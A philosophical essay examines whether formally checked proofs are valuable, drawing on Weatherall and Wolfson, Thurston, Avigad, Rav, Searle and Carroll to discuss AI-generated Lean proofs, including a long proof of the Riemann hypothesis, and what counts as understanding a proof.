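If formal correctness doesn't make proofs valuable, we need another explanation of why good proofs are nearly always formalizable. Weatherall and Wolfson propose that logicians designed formal systems to capture such proofs. On their account, mathematical logic is a mathematical theory of what mathematicians do, much as a theory of gravity describes how planets move. Gentzen, for instance, wanted a formalism that reflected the reasoning in actual proofs. Calling a proof wrong because it doesn't fit the formalism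 would be like calling Mercury's orbit wrong because it departs from Newton's predictions.

DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis opened the 1977 version of their paper with the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who asked how anyone could show that a precise definition of correctness matches a vague intuitive one. Rosser added that the average mathematician "should not forget that his intuition is the final authority".

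The analogy with planets is limited, though, because mathematicians change their practice when they find a discrepancy, whereas Mercury kept its orbit. After Russell's letter to Frege, they stopped assuming that every condition defines a set. Similarly, people built the first clocks to match the sun, and now use clocks to measure how irregular the sun's apparent motion is. A description can thus become a standard for judging what it described. Weatherall and Wolfson allow that a failed formalization can expose a real error, as an engineer's model can expose a weak point in a bridge, but they deny that the model is why the bridge stands or falls.

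### Whether they change the subject

A defender of the Standard View may answer that it was only ever about justification, meaning what entitles us to believe a theorem. This is compatible with proofs also teaching, inspiring and occasionally misleading people in fruitful ways. Avigad agrees that a proof can be formally correct without being valuable. In February 2026, AI tools from the company Math, Inc. unexpectedly completed the formal proof of Maryna Viazovska's theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions. DeDeo and Duede quote Avigad's comment that the formalization was "close to worthless" on its own, because nobody had doubted the theorem. People had joined the project to understand the result better and to build a library for later work.

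Weatherall and Wolfson respond that if the Standard View is compatible with everything they say, it describes a correlation between rigour and formalizability and explains little about how mathematicians acquire knowledge. They also dispute its account of justification, since mathematicians normally believe a theorem because of ordinary arguments and infer from those arguments that a formal proof could be found.

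The reply that they have changed the subject succeeds against most of their argument. They accept that an incorrect proof justifies nothing by itself, that justification ultimately needs mathematically correct arguments, and that such arguments can very likely be formalized. Given these concessions, their argument does not refute the "if and only if" of the Standard View. The fruitful mistakes refute only the stronger thesis that formal correctness is what makes proofs worth having.

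Their second response is stronger, because it concerns the order of explanation. It was plainly right for most of the history of mathematics, but it does not fit the Riemann hypothesis, where Lean's acceptance came first and was the main reason to believe the theorem. People still had to judge the definitions and the checkers by informal means, as Weatherall and Wolfson could point out, but those people were judging the formal proof, and no ordinary proof had convinced them beforehand.

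### A checked derivation that nobody has read

The positions differ most over a derivation that a reliable checker has accepted and no person has read. If its formal statement is right, the derivation justifies the theorem on all three accounts. For Avigad, this is because a derivation of the right statement is always enough. For Azzouni, it is because the derivation is what an ordinary proof is supposed to indicate. On Hamami's version, however, the derivation shows a published ordinary proof to be rigorous only if it was produced by translating that proof.

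Easwaran's requirement is harder to apply. No expert becomes convinced by considering 17 million lines, but a reader who doubts the result can rerun a checker or write a new one. A reader can't check an author's random choices this way. The derivation is transferable if rerunning a check counts as considering the steps. Otherwise, the expert is relying on a machine's report, as with any large computation. The first interpretation preserves the reason for rejecting probabilistic proofs, which is that they require the reader to trust the author.

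De Millo and colleagues would expect such a derivation to persuade nobody, but they were wrong, at least where a community has tested the checker. Weatherall and Wolfson hold that a machine's proof, even a perfectly sound one, has value only to the extent that it prompts mathematicians to think. The theorems that depended on the Riemann hypothesis are again a problem for this view. The claim is nearly trivial if using a result as a premise counts as thinking with it, and false otherwise.

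### The evidence from autoformalization

If the Standard View is right, it should be possible to formalize correct proofs with enough effort. Until recently few people tried, because the work took years. Hales describes how quickly that changed. In January 2026 Josef Urban reported 130,000 lines of formal topology, produced in two weeks and covering large parts of a standard textbook. In March, Math, Inc. announced a formal proof of the sphere-packing theorem in 24 dimensions, about 500,000 lines long and later pruned to 200,000. A formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem followed in September, and a new project aims to formalize all known mathematics.

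These successes are good evidence for the thin reading. They cover many fields, and Urban's work used a proof assistant based on set theory instead of Lean's type theory, so they don't depend on one formal system. The record is somewhat selective, because teams announce the projects they finish. A failed attempt could also mean that the proof was wrong or that the AI wasn't good enough.

They are much weaker evidence for the thick reading, because an AI system may repair a faulty argument while formalizing it, as the previous section described. Hamami's translation could not do this, because a wrong step has no valid expansion. When people formalize a proof by hand, they usually leave more evidence that the formal proof matches the original. DeDeo and Duede compare the 13,000-word proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result about sets with few distinct sums, with its Lean version.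 The paper has 17 labelled results and the Lean version has at least 910 declarations, so a reader can compare the two arguments at many intermediate points.

A better test would be to give a translator published proofs, some with known errors, and forbid it to repair any errors. If the Standard View is right on its thick reading, the translator should be able to formalize the correct proofs by only filling gaps, and the faulty ones should fail at the faulty step.

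Even a perfect score would not favour the Standard View over Weatherall and Wolfson, who also expect good proofs to formalize because logicians built formal systems to capture such proofs. If a proof that mathematicians accept failed to formalize repeatedly, a defender of the Standard View would withdraw it, while Weatherall and Wolfson would expect logicians to look for a new system. People who formalize mathematics treat such failures as gaps or errors in the written proof and repair them there. That favours the Standard View as a description of how they now use formal systems, though none of them has yet met a proof that resisted every repair and still seemed right.

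## Understanding and what a checked proof leaves out

Someone can have good reason to believe a theorem without seeing why it is true. Park (2026), in *The Wandering Must Continue*, illustrates this with the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. A computer can add them one at a time and get 5,050. A person can instead write the numbers in a row from 1 to 100, then write them in reverse underneath. Each of the 100 columns adds up to 101, so the two rows together add up to 10,100, and one row adds up to half of that, 5,050. Lean would accept a proof by either method, but the columns also show why the total is 5,050, and the same method works for other sums. For the 100 numbers 5, 8, 11 and so on up to 302, each column adds up to 307, so the sum is 15,350. Someone who knew only the computer's total for the first sum would have to work out the second from scratch.

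Whether people understand a checked proof is a separate question from whether the system that produced it understands anything. People may learn a lot from a proof found by blind search, and a system that understood its proof perfectly could still present it in a form that nobody can follow.

### Understanding as the goal of mathematics

The Fields medallist William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians make progress by helping people understand mathematics, not by meeting a quota of theorems. As evidence, he described how people react to answers. Weatherall and Wolfson quote his example of beginners who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want the list. Similarly, he thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved in 1976 with a huge computer calculation,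 came from a wish to understand the proof and had little to do with doubts about the theorem.

In the 1970s Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians began to leave the subject. He later decided that he had given them answers when they wanted understanding, and that his papers had explained too little of how he thought.

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields medallists applied a similar argument to AI. Their declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, runs roughly as follows:

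1. The main goal of mathematics is understanding, and solving problems is a means to it and a proxy for it.
2. The proxy used to work, because solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other people then studied, simplified and taught.
3. AI companies now produce solutions directly, and often announce them before anyone has isolated the new ideas.
4. Pursuing solutions ever faster may therefore damage the goal they used to serve.

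In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, the medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) argues that the first premise does not hold for everyone. Gowers describes a spectrum from mathematicians who want understanding because it helps them solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand, and thinks it has been good to have both.

Gowers agrees that people learn from working on a problem, whether or not they solve it. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. The differences between the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are both 6, which is 3 × 2 × 1. He found that taking repeated differences of nth powers always leads to a constant, which helped him when he later studied polynomials. Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, so an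 existing solution need not spoil a problem for learners. The danger seems greater for researchers, who are less likely to spend years on a problem that a machine may solve first.

The best reply to Thurston and the medallists is that assurance counts as knowledge even without understanding. A doctor can know from trials that a drug works without knowing how, and a mathematician can likewise know that a theorem is true because reliable programs have checked its proof. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians already use many theorems they have not fully understood, and he concludes that building on machine-checked proofs adds to their tools.

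This reply refutes the claim that an opaque proof teaches us nothing. But Thurston's claim was about what mathematicians should aim for, and a doctor who knows that a drug works still has reason to find out how, because the mechanism may suggest other drugs.

*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay about the Navier–Stokes proof, asks mathematicians not to accept such a proof until it has been explained. If "acceptance" means belief, this asks too much, because people would have to suspend judgement on a theorem they have excellent evidence for. The request is more reasonable if acceptance means treating the result as a finished part of mathematics. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) separates the stages that the word "acceptance" covers. After someone has found a proof, others have to verify it, explain it clearly, digest it, and finally work it into the standard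 theory, and a proof checker completes only the verification.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

So far "understanding" has had no definition. Jeremy Avigad proposed one in *Understanding Proofs* (2008): to understand a proof is to be able to do certain things with it. Someone who understands a proof can, for example:

- fill in a step when a sceptic asks for details
- give an outline and pick out the main idea
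- say where the proof uses each hypothesis, and what goes wrong without it
- adapt the method to a related problem

Avigad's premise is that we judge someone's understanding of a proof by what they can do. A feeling of insight is not enough, since people often have it about arguments that turn out to be wrong.

One objection is that the abilities might be only symptoms of understanding. A student could memorise an outline and the answers to likely questions, and someone who understands a proof well may be bad at explaining it. Avigad's account can handle both cases. Memorised answers don't help with new questions, and a poor explainer can still show understanding by adapting the method. The account can't sharply separate understanding a proof from not understanding it, because people have these abilities to different degrees. That seems to be an advantage, since people say they understand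 part of a proof.

On this account, a checker's approval neither confirms nor undermines any of the abilities. A formal proof can support one of them, because a reader can open any step in Lean and see exactly which assumptions it uses.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Appel and Haken showed that every map must contain at least one of 1,936 arrangements of regions, and a computer then confirmed that none of these could occur in a smallest map needing five colours.

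Thomas Tymoczko's *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) made this a test case for what counts as a proof. His argument has four steps:

1. Mathematicians have always been able to survey a proof, meaning that they can go through all of it and check it.
2. Nobody can survey the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof.
3. People accept that part because experience tells them that the computer is reliable.
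4. If the theorem counts as proved, then the concept of proof has changed to allow evidence from experience.

The word "survey" comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. According to *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026), Wittgenstein required that people be able to recognise and reproduce a proof, but he did not require it to be short or easy.

Other philosophers answered Tymoczko in 1980. Paul Teller replied that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that this is not part of what makes it a proof, so finding another good way to check does not change the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that ordinary proofs rely on experience too, since a person who works through a long calculation trusts, for instance, that their memory is good and that they seldom make slips.

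Teller's answer seems right about proof, and it fits the case of the Riemann hypothesis, where people relied on several independently written checkers. Tymoczko was right that this kind of trust rests partly on experience. But neither shows that checking can replace surveying for purposes other than establishing a theorem. Someone who only reads a checker's "accepted" learns that the theorem holds, but has no chance to notice an idea in the proof that works elsewhere.

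### Rav's oracle

In *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999), Yehuda Rav imagines a machine called PYTHIAGORA that instantly answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical question. Rav knew that no such machine is possible, but argues that it would make proofs unnecessary if they served only to establish truth. Mathematicians would then lose the methods, concepts and connections they find while looking for proofs, so proofs must do more than establish truth. Enayat supports this conclusion by noting that mathematicians look for new proofs of theorems they already know to be true, because a second proof may remove a hypothesis or connect two fields.

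The argument is convincing, but Weatherall and Wolfson report that Rav also thought the machine would doom mathematics, and that does not follow from it. Knowing the answer does not stop people from looking for a proof, since they already look for second proofs of known results. The machine would also save them from spending years trying to prove a false lemma.

PYTHIAGORA could also supply proofs. A user could ask whether a theorem has a Lean proof of at most a million characters that begins with a given letter, and PYTHIAGORA could answer because the question is mathematical. By asking about each character in turn, the user could spell out an entire proof. The user would then have a formal proof that nobody understood, which is closer to the situation in 2026 than Rav's bare verdicts were. As Enayat observes, AI systems now deliver proofs, along with lemmas and alternative explanations.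 People can study, shorten and take apart a formal proof, which they can't do with a verdict.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines and in 76,000

Alpöge released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a readable paper. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge soon admitted that this figure was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's guess that most of the material is unnecessary.

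The guess was right. A version of about 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November, five days after the first, and it also passed the checks recorded in Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. At 30 seconds a line, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 70 years to read the original and about 16 weeks to read the short version. A determined person could therefore survey the short proof, which no one could do with the original, though they might read every line without seeing how the lines fit together.

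*Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, whose formal proof expands into hundreds of millions of elementary steps. Reading 300 million steps at 1,000 an hour would take a person 150 years of full-time work. Yu and Jia suspect that proofs by AI will often resist shortening. They cite theorems in logic showing that the proofs of some true statements cannot be made much shorter within a given system, but those theorems do not show that the Riemann hypothesis or any other famous problem is such a statement. Alpöge and Claude's first proof was more than 200 times longer than it had to be, so its length reflected how they found it more than how hard the theorem is.

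Yu and Jia would require every proof to have a shortened version that a given reader can check within a fixed time and that stays close enough to the original in meaning. They concede that there is no agreed measure of how much meaning a summary loses. Their sketch also replaces deep parts of the proof with cryptographic hashes, short codes that would reveal any change to the omitted text but don't help the reader understand it.

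An attempt to explain the proof shows how partial understanding can be. Rubinstein used three AI models to write a guide to the proof, which had grown to 265 pages by 22 November. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound for a certain weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that it derives from published theorems. It then reduces the upper bound to 13 numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. In Avigad's terms, a reader of the guide could outline how the theorem follows from the bound, but could not answer a sceptic who asked why the bound holds. The Lean proof assures the reader that the whole proof is correct, including the parts that the guide leaves unexplained.

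### "Odorless" proofs

Readers usually form an opinion of a proof before checking it. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, call this the proof's smell. A good smell comes partly from a sense of which step is hard, which steps are routine, and what is new. Authors also tend to include remarks about motivation, examples and possible extensions, which a formal proof does not need.

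Klowden and Tao worry that an AI trained only on formal correctness could write "odorless" proofs, which look well written and pass a checker but give much less insight than readers expect. This is plausible, since training that rewards only acceptance does not encourage anything else in a proof. They mention an early case, the AlphaProof system's solutions to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which were formally correct but contained redundant and inexplicable steps.

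The Riemann proof is not quite odorless, because nobody would mistake 17 million lines of Lean for a well-written proof. An odorless proof is harder to recognise, and Tao explains why in the later essay. AI can polish a text until the routine steps and the difficult ones seem equally easy. In a human proof, readers can tell where to slow down from an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. Tao learned to think like the mathematician Jean Bourgain by struggling through Bourgain's difficult papers.

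There is some evidence that AI proofs also differ from human ones in structure. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared which earlier results AI and human proofs cite when proving propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. Citations in separate AI runs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to those in the human proofs, and this held across models. The result shows a distinct style, but it doesn't show that AI proofs are harder to learn from, and an unfamiliar approach might even teach readers more.

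Levent Doğan, whose reply to the medallists appeared alongside Nguyen's, asks why an AI that is very good at proving theorems should stay bad at explaining them. Klowden and Tao's argument is about what training rewards, so it doesn't imply that AI must stay bad at explaining proofs. Tao also expects AI exposition to improve. But a developer can reward a correct Lean proof automatically, while a good explanation is much harder to score.

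### Achilles, the Tortoise and the kernel

Whether a system that proves theorems understands them depends partly on what it takes to follow a rule. Lewis Carroll's short dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows that following a rule is different from accepting a statement of it. The Tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, but not yet the conclusion, Z:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
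- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept a further statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees and adds C to the premises, but still does not accept Z. Achilles then asks the Tortoise to accept that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts that too, but still not Z, so the list of premises grows forever.

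The same thing happens in Lean. The earlier theorem "detach" derived q by applying hpq, a proof of p → q, to hp, a proof of p. We can add the rule itself as a premise, called hC:

```
theorem detach' (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (hpq : p → q)
    (hC : p → (p → q) → q) : q :=
  hC hp hpq
```

The proof with the extra premise still has to apply something. The old proof applied one function once, and this one applies hC to hp and then applies the result to hpq. A system with a million axioms and no rules of inference could prove only its axioms. Lean avoids the regress because its kernel contains code that carries out the application, and this code is not one of the premises.

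Carroll's regress shows that a reasoner needs some way of getting from premises to a conclusion, and that adding more premises cannot provide it. It does not show that this step requires understanding, since the kernel performs it without understanding anything.

The regress also does not show that language models can't follow rules. If a user writes a rule of logic in a prompt, the model, like the Tortoise, has one more statement to work with, and whether it applies the rule depends on its training. Training could give a model a reliable habit of drawing the right conclusion, just as schooling does for people. For the same reason, a model's stating a rule in its trace is only weak evidence that it followed the rule.

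The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used the regress to argue that knowing how to do something is more than knowing facts about it. Similarly, a human reader who cannot use the explanations in a proof will not understand it, however many the author adds.

### The Chinese room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) asks whether running the right program could be enough for understanding. In its thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes, copies out other shapes as the rulebook directs, and passes them back. To Chinese speakers, the answers look like those of a native speaker.

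Searle argues that the person in the Chinese room does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet still does not understand Chinese. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

According to the systems reply, the person is only one part of the system, as a processor is one part of a computer. The person doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of person, rulebook and notes might. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The person would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. Defenders say that the person's head would then contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, and that we can't infer anything about the second from the English speaker's ignorance.

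Searle's example shows that whatever carries out the rules need not understand what the symbols mean. Proof checking is a clear case, since someone who had never heard of Lean could check the proof above by looking up the type of each name and comparing symbols, and the result would be as trustworthy as if a logician had done it. The example does not rule out understanding in a larger system, because that would require assuming that the whole system lacks whatever the person lacks.

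Searle's Chinese room argument is less informative about language models than it may seem. A person could in principle do a model's arithmetic by hand, so if Searle is right, running the program isn't enough to make any model understand, no matter what it can do. But the argument assumes that the room answers every question perfectly, so it predicts no mistakes, and a model's failure on a test doesn't support it. If Searle is wrong, an existing model might understand, but the systems reply doesn't show that any does.

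Searle's view conflicts with Avigad's account if we apply that account to machines. A system that could outline a proof, defend each step and adapt the method would have all the abilities on Avigad's list, but Searle would say that it only imitated someone who understood. A mathematician who wants help with the proof can use those abilities whether or not the system understands it.

### Evidence of understanding

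Klowden and Tao treat the ability to explain and defend how one arrived at a proof as a sign of understanding that could still distinguish people from AI. They also ask whether people would demand a different test if a future system passed that one. One way to avoid this is to choose the tests in advance. Several of the abilities on Avigad's list could be tested in both people and AI systems, with a machine doing part of the scoring.

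| Evidence | What a machine could check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Applying the method to a new problem | Whether Lean accepts the new proof | Whether the problem is really new, and whether the proof uses the method |
| Knowing why a hypothesis matters | A counterexample to the theorem without it | Whether the person or system can say what role it plays in the proof |
| Spotting a misstated theorem | Verdicts on statements with known errors | Whether the answer key is right |
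| Explaining the proof | Whether readers then solve more problems | Whether the explanation fits this proof |

Some evidence of transfer already exists. Tao describes the second round of First Proof, in which researchers contributed ten problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Experts graded the answers of four AI systems that were publicly available in May 2026. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave a correct or nearly correct solution. The systems could not have copied those solutions, so they must have combined what they had learned in ways that fitted new problems. But this doesn't show that a system understands a particular proof. The Riemann proof also covers a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, so a better test would be to ask for a similar result about functions outside that family and check whether the new proof relies on the same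 main inequality.

It is easier to automate a test of whether a student or model understands why a theorem needs its hypotheses. The extreme value theorem, for example, requires a closed interval, which is one that includes its endpoints. We can ask for a counterexample when the endpoints are left out. The function f(x) = x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 has no maximum, and Lean can confirm this. A system that had memorised this textbook example would also pass, so the test is informative only when the theorem is unfamiliar.

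Results on detecting misstated theorems are mixed so far. On the FaithAlign benchmark, GPT-6 Astra could usually tell a faulty formal statement from a correct one but often missed some of the defects, which suggests a real but incomplete understanding of what the statements mean. The benchmark could score answers automatically only because experts had already marked the defects.

Explanations are the hardest to score. One could give some readers an explanation and others only the Lean proof, then set both groups new problems with machine-checked answers. If the first group did better, the explanation would have taught them something. Reuse is another possible measure. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of formal mathematics with AI, mentions a report that distinguishes code that a kernel accepts from code that people can read, maintain and reuse. A program can count how many later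 proofs use a lemma, although another AI might use it without anyone understanding it.

An explanation of a theorem can be mathematically correct even if it is wrong about how a model found the theorem, so readers who want to understand the theorem can judge the explanation by what it enables them to do. Park proposes residencies that would pay mathematicians to reconstruct and simplify major machine-made proofs, and would require them to deliver an explanation instead of a publication.
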